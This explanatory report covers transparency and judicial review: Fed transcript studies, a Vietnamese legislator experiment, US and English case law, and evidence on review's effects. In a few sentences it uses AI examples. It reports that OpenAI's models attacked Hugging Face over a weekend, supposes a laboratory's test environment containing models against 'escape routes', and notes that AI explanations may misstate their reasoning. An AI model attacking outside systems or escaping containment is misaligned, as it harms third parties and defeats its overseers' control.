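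Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested whether members became more reluctant to disagree. They recorded whether each member objected aloud to Greenspan's proposed interest rate at meetings from 1989 to 1997. They report in their summary of the study that members were less likely to object after 1993, after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The official votes, which the Fed had published all along, did not change, as one would expect if publishing what members said had made them quieter. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

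According to Meade's earlier article *The FOMC* (2005), committee members officially dissented 7.5% of the time but voiced disagreement in roughly 30% of discussions of the short-term interest rate. A drop in spoken objections could therefore deprive the committee of information that the votes didn't show.

Meade and Stasavage suggest that the change may have let Greenspan's views dominate policy. Their data don't show this, since they measured objections and not whether the interest rates were right. Their comparison of the years before and after 1993 also picks up anything else that changed at about the same time. For instance, the Clinton administration was appointing more academic economists to the Fed's board, and central bankers everywhere may have begun discussing policy in more technical terms.

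Hansen and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by comparing members with each other, which removes the effect of events that affect the whole committee equally. Publicity should affect newcomers more than veterans, whose ability is already known, because newcomers have more of a reputation to make. The researchers followed the 19 members serving in October 1993 over the four years before and after the change, and used software to count words and sort the language of the transcripts into 40 topics.

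The study also separates two parts of each meeting. Members first presented their prepared views of the economy, then discussed what to do about interest rates, where they had to react to Greenspan's proposal on the spot. The right-hand column below compares a member with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. It shows how much more the less experienced member's behaviour changed, as a percentage of the average before the change.

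| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for less experienced members |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Words spoken, policy discussion | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more. They cited more figures, and in the economic discussion they raised a wider range of topics than their colleagues did. But in the policy discussion they made fewer, longer statements, asked fewer questions and covered a narrower range of topics. The software's estimate of how likely they were to go along with Greenspan also rose by 3.5% relative to veterans. Greenspan was therefore partly right that the discussion would become sterile, though he had not mentioned the extra preparation.

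Some of these results are firmer than others. As a check, Hansen and colleagues reran the comparison as if the change had happened in October 1990. They mostly found no effect, as expected. But the estimate for numbers cited in the economic discussion was about as large as the real one, although not statistically significant, so that measure is weaker evidence of extra preparation than the table suggests. The result on agreement with Greenspan is small, and it lost statistical significance when they sorted the language into 70 topics instead of 40. When they applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's original measure of spoken dissent, the result pointed in the same direction but wasn't significant either.

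To weigh preparation against conformity, the researchers measured members' influence. They counted a member as influential if other members, especially influential ones, later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, and their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to that of veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that the effect on preparation was at least as strong as the effect on conformity.

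That conclusion is reasonable but goes a little further than the measure can support. Colleagues who take up a topic presumably found it worth discussing, but a committee can also follow a newcomer in the wrong direction. Neither study tests whether publication improved monetary policy, which would require comparing the committee's decisions with what it should have done given what was known at the time.

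Members might also have argued as much as ever but settled their differences privately before each meeting, leaving less argument in the transcripts. Greenspan did visit the Washington-based governors individually before meetings. Hansen and colleagues therefore looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, who had fewer chances to talk with him informally, and the effects got stronger. This makes private meetings unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't rule out phone calls.

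*How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) offers another reason for members' silence. It finds that policymakers' disagreements last over time and often come from different beliefs about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. It attributes the committee's united front to internal dynamics, above all the unusual power of the chair. A member may keep quiet because the chair will get his way regardless, in which case publication would add to a pressure that already existed.

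The Fed results may also not apply elsewhere because they concern nearly complete records of what named speakers said, released after five years. FOI requests mostly produce written documents, sometimes within weeks, and Malesky and colleagues note that most countries withhold working papers at least until the decision has been carried out.

### Vietnamese legislators under a spotlight

Unlike the Fed researchers, Malesky and colleagues chose at random who would receive publicity. They worked with VietnamNet, a popular online newspaper, which built web pages for 144 members of Vietnam's National Assembly. During the June 2010 session, each page showed a daily scorecard of the delegate's speeches and questions, including how many of the questions criticised the government. Another 318 delegates, the comparison group, got no page. The newspaper's new section attracted 1.3 million page views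 in its first four months.

On average, the pages made no measurable difference to how many questions delegates asked or how critical the questions were. But more people could read the pages in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight internet subscriptions per 100 residents. There, the researchers estimate that delegates with a page asked one fewer question than the comparison group and that the critical share of their questions fell by 12 percentage points more. Where internet use was higher, delegates with a page also made more speeches in debates on draft laws. These debates rarely embarrass a minister, so publicity seems to have pushed the delegates towards safer work.

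James Anderson of the World Bank disputes this reading in *Sunshine works* (2013), arguing that the same results, interpreted correctly, predict a net positive effect. More than 80% of delegates came from places where the predicted effect of a page was positive, though not statistically significant. The original estimates support him on this point, since the predicted effect turns negative only above about 1.5 subscriptions per 100 residents, slightly more than the average delegate's province had. Anderson also notes that the two groups of delegates already differed before the experiment began.

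The negative finding is also less reliable than the finding of no average effect. Malesky and colleagues assigned the web pages at random but could not assign internet access, and Vietnam's biggest cities differ from its rural provinces in many other ways. They adjusted for wealth, population and several other differences, but they call this part of their analysis more speculative.

The 2011 election results may be more informative. Delegates with a web page were 10% less likely to win re-election. Voters do not seem to have been responsible, because the researchers found no sign that they reacted to the pages. Party officials were less likely to renominate these delegates, or placed them in harder-to-win districts. In a pilot study in Uganda, where legislators face competitive elections, Humphreys and Weinstein had found that scorecards made members of parliament 50% more likely to take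 part in later sessions.

The difference may be due to who can punish the speaker. A Ugandan legislator has to please voters, who may like to see a minister under pressure, while a Vietnamese delegate depends on the leaders whom the questions embarrass. Officials and employees in any country are in a similar position to the delegate if their promotion depends on the person they would be criticising.

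Delegates can also become better prepared without publicity. In a later experiment in the same assembly, before the 2018 session, Todd, Malesky and colleagues (2021) gave some delegates information about citizens' opinions. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, these delegates prepared more for debates and were more likely to speak than those who received nothing, although the evidence on what they said was mixed.

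## How judicial review works

A freedom-of-information request can reveal a bad decision, but to have it undone, someone must ask a court for judicial review, in which a judge examines the decision but does not replace it with their own.

In the United States, most of the rules for judicial review come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946 to govern federal agencies. In England, judges developed them largely case by case. In both countries, a claimant must meet several preliminary requirements before a judge will review the decision.

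### Who can sue, and over what

American federal courts hear only concrete disputes, so a claimant needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the agency caused and a court can remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had made an abortion pill too easy to get, because they did not prescribe or use the drug.

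The standing requirement makes it easier to challenge an agency for being too strict than for being too lax. A company whose product an agency restricts almost always has standing. Someone who thinks the agency has approved a dangerous product must show that it endangers them personally, which is difficult when the risk is small or falls on the whole population.

Under English law, a claimant needs only a "sufficient interest" in the matter to seek judicial review, and judges have often accepted that campaign groups have one. In 1994, the World Development Movement, an anti-poverty group, successfully challenged British aid for a dam in Malaysia, although it had no obvious personal stake in the project.

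The court must also have the power to review the act being challenged. American judges presume they do, but Congress can rule it out. According to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026), the Supreme Court held in *Mullins v. Doe* that an immigration statute barred APA challenges to decisions about temporary protection for foreign nationals, including challenges to the procedures behind those decisions. An agency's inaction is also hard to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the FDA to stop states from carrying out executions with drugs it had approved only for medical uses. The Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's choice not to enforce the law.

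The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people challenge only final agency action, meaning action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A licence qualifies, while an internal memo usually does not. If a public AI laboratory formally approved a model for release, that would probably be final. But if on-call staff decided to let a test continue, a judge might well consider that day-to-day management and decline to review it.

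English claimants must normally apply promptly, and within three months at the latest. A judge must then agree that the case is arguable before it can go ahead. The default American time limit is six years, although many statutes set a much shorter one.

### What the judge reads

In an American case, the agency compiles the decision record, and the judge normally considers only that record. Witnesses don't testify, and claimants rarely get discovery, in which each side can compel the other to produce documents and give testimony. Agencies also tend to leave out memos that the deliberative process privilege protects, though some judges make them list the omissions. A test team's early warning could therefore be missing from both the court's papers and an FOI release.

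Judges also apply a "presumption of regularity": they assume that officials did their jobs properly and gave their real reasons. A claimant needs strong evidence to overcome it. In 2019, for instance, the Supreme Court found that the commerce secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents conduct by federal officials since January 2025 that has led courts to stop giving the government this benefit of the doubt.

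English courts rely on the public body's duty of candour to the court instead of a fixed record like the American one. The duty requires the body to explain accurately how it made the decision and to volunteer relevant facts, including those that weaken its case. Its officials usually do this in written statements, and judges seldom allow anyone to cross-examine the officials.

### The grounds in America and England

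Section 706 of the APA lists the faults for which an American court can set a decision aside. In 1984 Lord Diplock, a senior English judge, classified the English grounds for review as illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety. The two lists overlap a good deal but group the faults differently.

| What went wrong | American ground | English ground |
|---|---|---|
| The body exceeded its powers or misread the law | Action beyond its authority or contrary to law | Illegality |
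| It ignored something it had to consider | Arbitrary and capricious | Illegality |
| Its reasoning does not support its decision | Arbitrary and capricious | Irrationality |
| It skipped a required step or treated someone unfairly | Failure to follow required procedure | Procedural impropriety |

Traditionally, a claimant could establish the ground of irrationality only if no sensible authority could have made the decision. More recently, English judges have also found irrationality where the reasoning contains a serious logical gap. They examine a decision more closely if it interferes with human rights, asking whether the interference was proportionate to its purpose.

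Diplock's own case shows how national security can override a sound claim. Margaret Thatcher's government had banned trade unions at GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, without consulting them. The judges thought the unions would ordinarily have been entitled to consultation, but accepted the government's evidence that giving notice could have provoked disruption and endangered national security.

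### The seatbelt case

The leading American account of "arbitrary and capricious" comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977, the government ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect occupants without requiring them to do anything. Manufacturers could choose airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new administration and with the car industry in difficulty, NHTSA withdrew the requirement before it took effect.

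NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars, but they now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Drivers could unhook most of these belts and leave them unhooked. The agency did not claim that the technology had failed, but it said it could not reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and it no longer thought the benefits justified a cost of around $1 billion. The car insurer State Farm and an insurers' trade association sued.

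Justice White, writing for the Court, said that a judge must not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. But the agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". He listed four errors that would normally make a rule arbitrary:

- relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider;
- entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem;
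- giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence before the agency;
- reaching a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view.

NHTSA had failed to consider an important option, which was to require airbags in every car. The agency still believed that airbags worked, so requiring them was the obvious answer if detachable belts were useless. White found "not one sentence" about this option in the agency's explanation. He did not expect officials to study every conceivable alternative, but they had already approved airbags under the rule they were withdrawing.

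The agency also didn't adequately explain why it rejected automatic belts that drivers could not detach. It had grouped them with devices that stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up, which the public had hated. But a non-detachable belt doesn't stop anyone from starting the car, and the agency had earlier accepted that people could escape from one in an emergency. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA owed an explanation on airbags and non-detachable belts.

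The justices split over the detachable belts. In surveys, people whose cars had automatic belts used them more than twice as often as people with manual ones. NHTSA replied that these drivers were not typical and that their cars wouldn't start unless the belts were fastened. The five justices in the majority left that judgment to the agency but thought it had overlooked the effect of inertia. An ordinary belt needs fastening on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so many might have left an automatic belt attached.

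Justice Rehnquist and three colleagues found the agency's explanation of this point adequate. He also thought that a new administration could reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from its predecessor. The majority said it would not substitute its judgment for NHTSA's, but it came close to doing so in its point about inertia, because a judge can't always test an agency's reasoning without forming a view of the evidence.

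The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which still had to decide whether automatic belts would increase use and whether the costs were reasonable, bearing in mind that Congress had put safety first. The Court did not order the agency to require airbags or follow a particular procedure, and NHTSA could withdraw the requirement again if it could justify doing so. According to the Department of Justice, the transportation secretary instead adopted a new rule requiring passive restraints, phased in over four years from September 1986.

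### Why later reasons do not count

The carmakers gave the Supreme Court reasons for rejecting an airbags-only rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and likely public opposition. These may have been good reasons, but the justices refused to consider them because the agency had not given them itself.

They were applying a principle from a dispute over company shares. The managers of a water utility's holding company had bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. Converting those shares would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC refused to allow the conversion, reasoning that principles the courts had already established prohibited managers from profiting this way.

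In *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), the Supreme Court found that earlier cases did not establish the principle the SEC had relied on. The SEC might have justified the same order from its own experience of regulating utilities, but it hadn't, so the Court sent the case back. The SEC then reached the same result on a different ground, that managers who buy shares during a reorganisation have the opportunity and temptation to manipulate it. The Court upheld the second decision in 1947.

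Judges can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. By contrast, as *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, they regularly uphold statutes for reasons that Congress never gave, and appeal courts can affirm a ruling that a lower court reached by faulty reasoning. Agencies are treated differently because Congress has assigned the decision to particular officials, and a judge who supplied a better reason would be making it for them.

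The *Chenery* rule gives officials an incentive to work out their reasons before they act, because their lawyers can't supply new ones in court. It also means that a claimant can win the case and gain nothing, as the utility's managers did. Under *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), an agency may respond to a remand either by giving a fuller account of its original reasoning or by making a new decision.

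*Regents* concerned the decision to end a programme protecting immigrants who had arrived as children. Nine months after that decision, a new secretary of homeland security wrote a memo defending it instead of making a new decision. The Court disregarded most of the memo because its arguments bore little relation to her predecessor's. English judges are similarly wary of reasons given after a challenge begins, although they sometimes let an authority clarify the reasons it has already given.

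### When judges defer

In the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of fuel for nuclear power plants. It assumed that long-lived waste, once buried in a sealed salt bed, would release nothing. The commission admitted that this was uncertain, since a geological fault, a meteor strike or human intrusion could let water in. But it told the boards that licensed individual plants to assume zero release. An appeal court rejected the rule because it prevented the uncertainty from affecting any licence.

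The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice O'Connor noted that the assumption had a limited purpose and that the commission had deliberately overestimated other releases. She also said that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

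The argument for deference is partly about expertise and partly about authority. Nobody could run an experiment to see how a salt bed would behave over thousands of years. A judge who rejected the commission's forecast would have had to rely on another uncertain one, despite having less expertise than the commission, to which Congress had entrusted the choice.

*Baltimore Gas* is narrower than that language suggests. No party seriously disputed that zero release was the most likely outcome, so the Court did not have to choose between rival scientific forecasts. The commission had also disclosed the main risks and published staff studies of them. *State Farm*, decided 18 days later, shows that an agency can lose in court if it doesn't address an obvious problem. If a public laboratory predicted that a test environment would contain its models, a judge would probably defer to a prediction that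 addressed the known escape routes, but a bare assurance would deserve much less weight.

Strong deference can also encourage officials to present a policy choice as a scientific finding. Engineers can estimate the chance of a leak, but how large a chance the public should tolerate is a policy choice. If an agency hides that choice in a technical forecast, a judge may defer to both.

Until 2024, under a 1984 decision called *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring-fishing companies challenged a rule that could make them pay up to $710 a day for government-approved observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, particularly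 if it draws on technical knowledge.

Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the APA still requires courts to defer to agencies on policymaking and fact-finding, and he cited *State Farm* as an example of the review that continues. Congress can leave an agency some discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "reasonable". A judge then decides where that discretion ends and whether the agency has reasoned properly within it. JD Supra notes that the Court also left in place its earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron*.

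If a statute required a licence for any AI model that could cause "mass harm", judges would decide what "mass harm" means under *Loper Bright*, unless Congress had left the definition to the agency. They would still defer to the agency's finding that a particular model could help someone build a biological weapon.

The Court reaffirmed deference on matters of judgment a year later, in a case about a proposed railway in Utah. An appeals court had faulted the federal railway regulator for not examining the effects of related but separate projects. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the justices reversed that ruling 8–0. Crowell & Moring report that Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, summed up the governing principle as "Deference". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the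 Court clarified the existing standard, modified it or created a new one. The law in the case requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't dictate their decisions, so judges may defer less under a statute that sets a safety standard.

### What happens when the claimant wins

When an American court finds an agency rule unlawful, it ordinarily vacates the rule, which cancels it for everyone. This may soon change. WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026) reports that in October 2026, the government asked the Supreme Court to hold that the Administrative Procedure Act does not let judges cancel a rule for people who haven't sued. If the Court disagrees, the government wants it to hold that vacatur is optional.

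Some judges already send a decision back to the agency without cancelling it, so that it stays in force while officials reconsider. Marotta writes in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* that the Supreme Court has never ruled on this practice, but that the railway decision could be read as endorsing it. According to a post on Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog, *Regents* implicitly rejected it. The disagreement matters when an agency has approved something dangerous, because the activity normally has to stop if the judge cancels the approval but can continue during the reconsideration if the judge does not.

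English judges can quash a decision, forbid or require an action, or declare what the law is. Since 2022, they have also been able to delay the effect of a quashing order. But they must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error. The American *Chenery* rule is stricter on agencies, which can lose even when a better explanation would have supported the same decision.

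### Where review fails

Judicial review usually comes too late to prevent a fast-moving accident. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, and a court would probably not have held a hearing before the damage was done, even if OpenAI had been a public laboratory. A claimant who learns of a plan early can ask for an emergency order, but must usually show a good case and a risk of serious harm, often without having seen the agency's records.

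Ordinary cases take much longer. The nuclear commission adopted its first version of the waste rule in 1974, and the Supreme Court ended the litigation in 1983. The delay can also hold up lawful projects. In the railway case, Kavanaugh complained that judges had turned a modest environmental law into "a judicial oak that has hindered infrastructure development", as quoted in The New York Times' *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025).

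Legal costs discourage many claimants. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, although individuals and smaller organisations can sometimes recover their costs if they win and the government's position was not substantially justified. In England, the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs, which seriously deters anyone without rich backers, although environmental claimants can have their liability capped.

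Even with lower costs, a court can't begin a case on its own. In *State Farm*, insurers had both the money to sue and a commercial reason to want fewer injuries. Many safety decisions have no such opponent, because the company that benefits from a lax approval won't challenge it, and the people at risk may not know about it or may lack standing.

Judges are also better at noticing omissions than at assessing technical work. They needed no engineering knowledge to see that NHTSA had said nothing about requiring airbags and to ask why. They would have found it much harder to spot a subtle flaw in a model of how water moves through salt. An agency that mentions every objection can therefore make a weak prediction hard to challenge.

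Artificial intelligence may make this worse by separating the stated reasons from the real ones. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* warns that when an agency relies on an AI system's recommendation, its officials may not know which factors affected the result. The system's own explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Officials can also invent a respectable reason after making up their minds, but in exceptional cases they can be questioned under oath, and colleagues may have kept notes of what was said.

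## What judicial review does to the quality of official decisions

After losing the *Chenery* case, the Securities and Exchange Commission reached the same result for a different reason. If agencies usually respond this way, judicial review takes a lot of time and money and changes very little. Its supporters think that officials who lose in court often change their decisions, and that the fear of losing makes them more careful in cases nobody challenges. Its critics think the same fear makes officials slow and timid. Evidence about what officials do after losing in court is decent, but evidence about how the fear of losing affects them is much weaker.

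### What happens after the claimant wins

Law professors who argue for stricter or looser review usually assume that agencies do what courts tell them. Schuck and Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) examined that assumption for US federal agencies whose decisions had gone to the appeal courts. According to Bondy, Platt and Sunkin's *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (2015), 40% of remands led to major changes in the challenger's favour.

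In *Judicial review outcomes* and a related 2004 book chapter, Creyke and McMillan examined what Australian agencies did after a court ruled against them. Bondy and colleagues report that when the Federal Court set a decision aside, the applicant eventually got a favourable outcome about 60% of the time. Creyke and McMillan concluded that agencies do not routinely make the same decision again after losing in court.

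Bondy and colleagues then collected all 502 judicial reviews in England and Wales that reached a final hearing between July 2010 and February 2012. Claimants won 44% of them, at least in part. The researchers sent questionnaires to the claimants' lawyers in 407 of the cases, got 198 back, and interviewed lawyers about 56 cases.

In 43 of these cases, a court had invalidated a public body's decision. By the time the lawyers replied, the public body had decided again in 34 of them, reaching the same result in four and favouring the claimant in the other 30 (88%). For example, a language school kept its licence, and a prisoner was free after a new parole review. Even if all nine outstanding decisions had gone against the claimants, 70% of the 43 cases would have ended in the claimant's favour.

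The missing questionnaires are a bigger problem than the missing decisions. About half of the claimants' lawyers didn't reply, and those whose clients did well after winning may have been more willing to respond. The lawyers who replied had won about as often as the whole group, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show that their clients did equally well afterwards. The public bodies' own lawyers could have provided a check, but only 52 of the 211 the researchers approached replied, and the public body had won in about three-quarters of those cases.

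These percentages are not a sound basis for ranking the three countries, because a "major change" is harder to achieve than a "favourable outcome" and the mix of cases differs. Many of the English cases in which public bodies decided again were about immigration, social care and prisons, where an official can often grant what one person wants without rewriting a policy.

Claimants sometimes gained from cases they lost. Their lawyers reported at least one tangible benefit in 40% of the dismissed claims, compared with 79% of the successful ones. American prisoners, for instance, lost a case arguing that the British government had acted unlawfully by not stopping exports of a drug used in executions, but the government stopped the exports anyway. One council successfully defended cuts to its social care budget, then dropped some of them, rewrote its procedure for checking the effects on disabled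 people and trained its decision-makers. Counting only the decisions that courts set aside would miss these changes. But lawyers can't be sure that a lawsuit caused the policy change that followed it.

### Why a changed result may not be a better one

Researchers count changed results because quality is hard to measure, but a decision can improve without its result changing. In one of the English cases, a court ruled against a professional disciplinary panel that had accepted hearsay evidence. The professional body then called the witness to testify in person and eventually got the disciplinary action it had originally wanted. Researchers counting changed results would record this as a failure of judicial review, although the second decision rested on better evidence.

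A changed decision can also be a worse one. Bondy and colleagues suggest that some public bodies reconsidered in light of the judgment, while others had new information or wanted to avoid another lawsuit. An authority that gives in to a disabled person usually spends more on care, but if an agency gives in to a company fighting a safety restriction, the public may bear a greater risk, even though the figures would count the company as a successful claimant. A better test would be to have independent experts compare the old and new decisions without knowing which was which.

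The cases that reach a judge are also unrepresentative. Housing and homelessness made up about a quarter of the claims filed in England and Wales, according to earlier research that Bondy and colleagues cite, but only 2% of the final judgments. In that research, 62% of homelessness claims settled before a judge had decided whether they could go ahead. Councils probably concede many of the strongest claims early and fight the weaker ones, so claimants can do badly at final hearings even where officials often break the law.

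Settlements can distort the overall success rate too. The Ministry of Justice reported that judges found for the claimant at a final hearing in only 1% of the claims lodged in 2013. Bondy and colleagues call the ministry's reading of such figures "grossly misleading", because it treats claims the authority conceded early as failures. Their own success rate of 44% covers only claims that nobody settled or abandoned. Neither figure measures how often officials decide unlawfully, since most decisions are never challenged.

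### Whether being sued improves a council

To find out whether judicial review improves decisions that nobody challenges, researchers need a measure of an authority's work as a whole. *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (Platt, Sunkin and Calvo, 2009; journal version 2010) used the star ratings that central government gave English councils. The ratings ran from zero to four and covered services well beyond those that people had challenged in court.

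The researchers followed 149 councils from 2002 to 2005. The average council faced five challenges a year, though one faced 103 in 2002. They adjusted statistically for deprivation, population and type of council, and for lasting differences between councils that they couldn't observe, such as staff morale.

Platt and colleagues found that councils that faced more challenges had lower ratings. This suggests that people sue badly run councils more often, and it counts against the idea that lawsuits are random nuisances. They also found no clear link between the number of legal-aid law firms in an area and the number of challenges, after allowing for the local population's characteristics.

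Their main finding was that, among councils facing the same number of challenges, those where the number had risen had better ratings. They interpret this as a shock effect, in which an unusual burst of lawsuits pushes a council to improve. They also argue that this finding makes the opposite explanation unlikely, because if lawsuits drained money from services, an increase could only do harm.

The published estimates support this interpretation less than they first appear to. The table applies them to three invented councils that are identical except for the number of challenges they face, assuming that "change" means this year's challenges minus last year's. The final column shows how much the challenges lower each council's predicted position on the model's underlying scale. On that scale, the bands for one, two and three stars are each 1.8 to 3.4 points wide.

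| Council | Challenges last year | Challenges this year | Effect on predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heavily challenged | 10 | 10 | −0.51 |
| Sudden increase | 5 | 10 | −0.35 |
| Always lightly challenged | 5 | 5 | −0.25 |

The council whose challenges suddenly rose from five to 10 does better than the one with 10 in both years, which is the comparison Platt and colleagues emphasise. But it also had fewer challenges last year, so it may have been the better council all along. It does slightly worse than the council whose challenges stayed at five, and that is the comparison that would show whether five extra lawsuits help. On this reading, the model doesn't show that being sued more raises a council's rating, and all the differences are small.

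Platt and colleagues themselves caution that another factor, such as a new chief executive or an unpopular reorganisation, might both provoke lawsuits against a council and improve its rating. Nobody knows how long a council takes to change after a lawsuit. Many critics also said that councils could manipulate the ratings and that the ratings rewarded attention to central government's priorities.

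The researchers' 42 interviews, mostly with council officials, give a clearer idea of how review could help. A court ruled that the London borough of Hillingdon had misunderstood its duty to young people who had arrived in Britain alone as asylum-seeking children. Support for those it had looked after had to continue until they were 21, or longer if they stayed in full-time education. Staff welcomed the ruling because they now knew what the law required. Paying for the support was harder, because councils thought central government gave them too little money for it. A ruling can quickly correct officials' understanding of the law, but they may still be unable to follow it properly.

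### Housing officers who kept breaking the law

More than half of the challenges in the councils study concerned homelessness, housing or housing benefit, according to *Legal challenge helps councils improve*, an announcement from ISER, the University of Essex institute where Platt worked. If repeated lawsuits teach officials to follow the law, those in homelessness offices should have learned more than most.

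For *Judicial Review and Compliance with Administrative Law* (2004), the legal scholar Simon Halliday observed and interviewed staff who handled homelessness applications at three English councils with long experience of being sued. He found that unlawful decisions persisted at all three.

Halliday used these offices to work out the conditions that must hold for court rulings to change everyday decisions. Some concern the officers, who have to know what the courts have said, care about acting lawfully, and be able to apply a general ruling to the next applicant. An officer who knows the law well but doesn't care about acting lawfully may use that knowledge to write refusals that are hard to challenge.

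Other conditions concern the office and the courts. Officers' legal duties compete with limited money and housing, managers who want cases closed, and officers' own views about which applicants deserve help. Courts also have to give clear and consistent guidance, which is difficult when each judgment depends heavily on the facts of one case.

Halliday's study covered only three offices, so it can't establish how common the problem is, or how staff would have behaved if nobody had ever sued. His findings could be compatible with a modest average benefit across England, because some councils may meet his conditions better than others. But watching officials at work reveals things that don't show up in outcome figures. If a council's officers learned to write refusal letters that were harder to challenge, without making better decisions, the council would lose fewer cases, and a researcher counting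 lost cases would conclude that its decisions had improved.

Councils have little financial reason to do more than that. English courts can't order an authority to pay compensation just because it acted unlawfully, so many defeats lead to little more than legal fees and some embarrassment. Platt and colleagues therefore put more weight on officials' professional pride and their wish to obey the law. If they are right, review may work best on officials who already want to decide properly.

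### The claim that review makes agencies slow

The American debate is mostly about rules that apply to whole industries. To make one, a federal agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments and then issues a final version with an explanation. In 1992, the law professor Thomas McGarity argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that this process had "ossified", a term he took from another lawyer, Donald Elliott. The article became the standard statement of the problem.

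*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) summarises the argument that judicial review has made it slower and harder for agencies to issue rules. On this account, federal judges began in the 1970s to demand fuller explanations and closer attention to alternatives, an approach that most lawyers think the Supreme Court endorsed in *State Farm*. Agency staff responded by spending years gathering evidence and drafting explanations that could survive a lawsuit. McGarity thought this led agencies to issue rules late, abandon proposals, fail to regulate at all or turn to less suitable methods. He and his allies also blamed Congress and the White House, but they blamed the courts most.

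Richard Pierce, another law professor, wrote in a 1995 article that courts rejected about half of the rules they reviewed. He argued that an agency will start few rules if it expects each one to take five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, with only a 50% chance that courts will uphold it.

The best-known example is NHTSA, the car-safety agency in *State Farm*. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how the agency moved away from rules in the mid-1970s and came to rely almost entirely on recalls. By their count, it had lost six of 12 court cases about its rules but only one about a recall.

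A rule can make every manufacturer build a safer car, but the agency has to defend a prediction about how well the new design will work. A recall is easier to defend, because the agency can point to parts that have already failed. But a recall is much weaker, since it usually comes after the cars are on the road and does little about dangers that all cars share. If Mashaw and Harfst are right, judges who wanted better reasoning encouraged the agency to avoid making rules, which needed the most reasoning.

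Their history makes this plausible, but one agency's experience isn't enough to prove it. NHTSA had other reasons to be wary of new rules, including public anger over cars that wouldn't start until their occupants had buckled up. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that a rule can appear to stall because of outside review when the real cause is uncertainty about policy or an argument inside the agency. Researchers need to compare many rules to separate these causes.

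### What large samples of rules show

Yackee and Yackee tested the theory on the Department of the Interior, whose agencies regulate matters such as mining, wildlife and national parks. They identified 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990. If stricter courts had paralysed the department, it should have issued fewer rules after the mid-1970s.

The Interior Department's average yearly output of both proposals and final rules was more than 50% higher from 1976 to 1990 than in the earlier period, excluding the early 1950s, when the department largely ignored the usual procedure. Output rose by over 170% at the Fish and Wildlife Service but fell by about a fifth at the National Park Service. The Bureau of Indian Affairs proposed 28% fewer rules and finished 36% fewer. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem is mixed and fairly weak, and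 that agencies still issued rules relatively quickly.

These trends depend heavily on what Congress asked the agencies to do. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave the Fish and Wildlife Service a large new job, and the Bureau of Mines almost stopped making rules after other bodies took over its mine-safety work. The rising total shows that review did not stop rulemaking, but it doesn't show how many more rules, if any, the department would have issued if courts had been more lenient.

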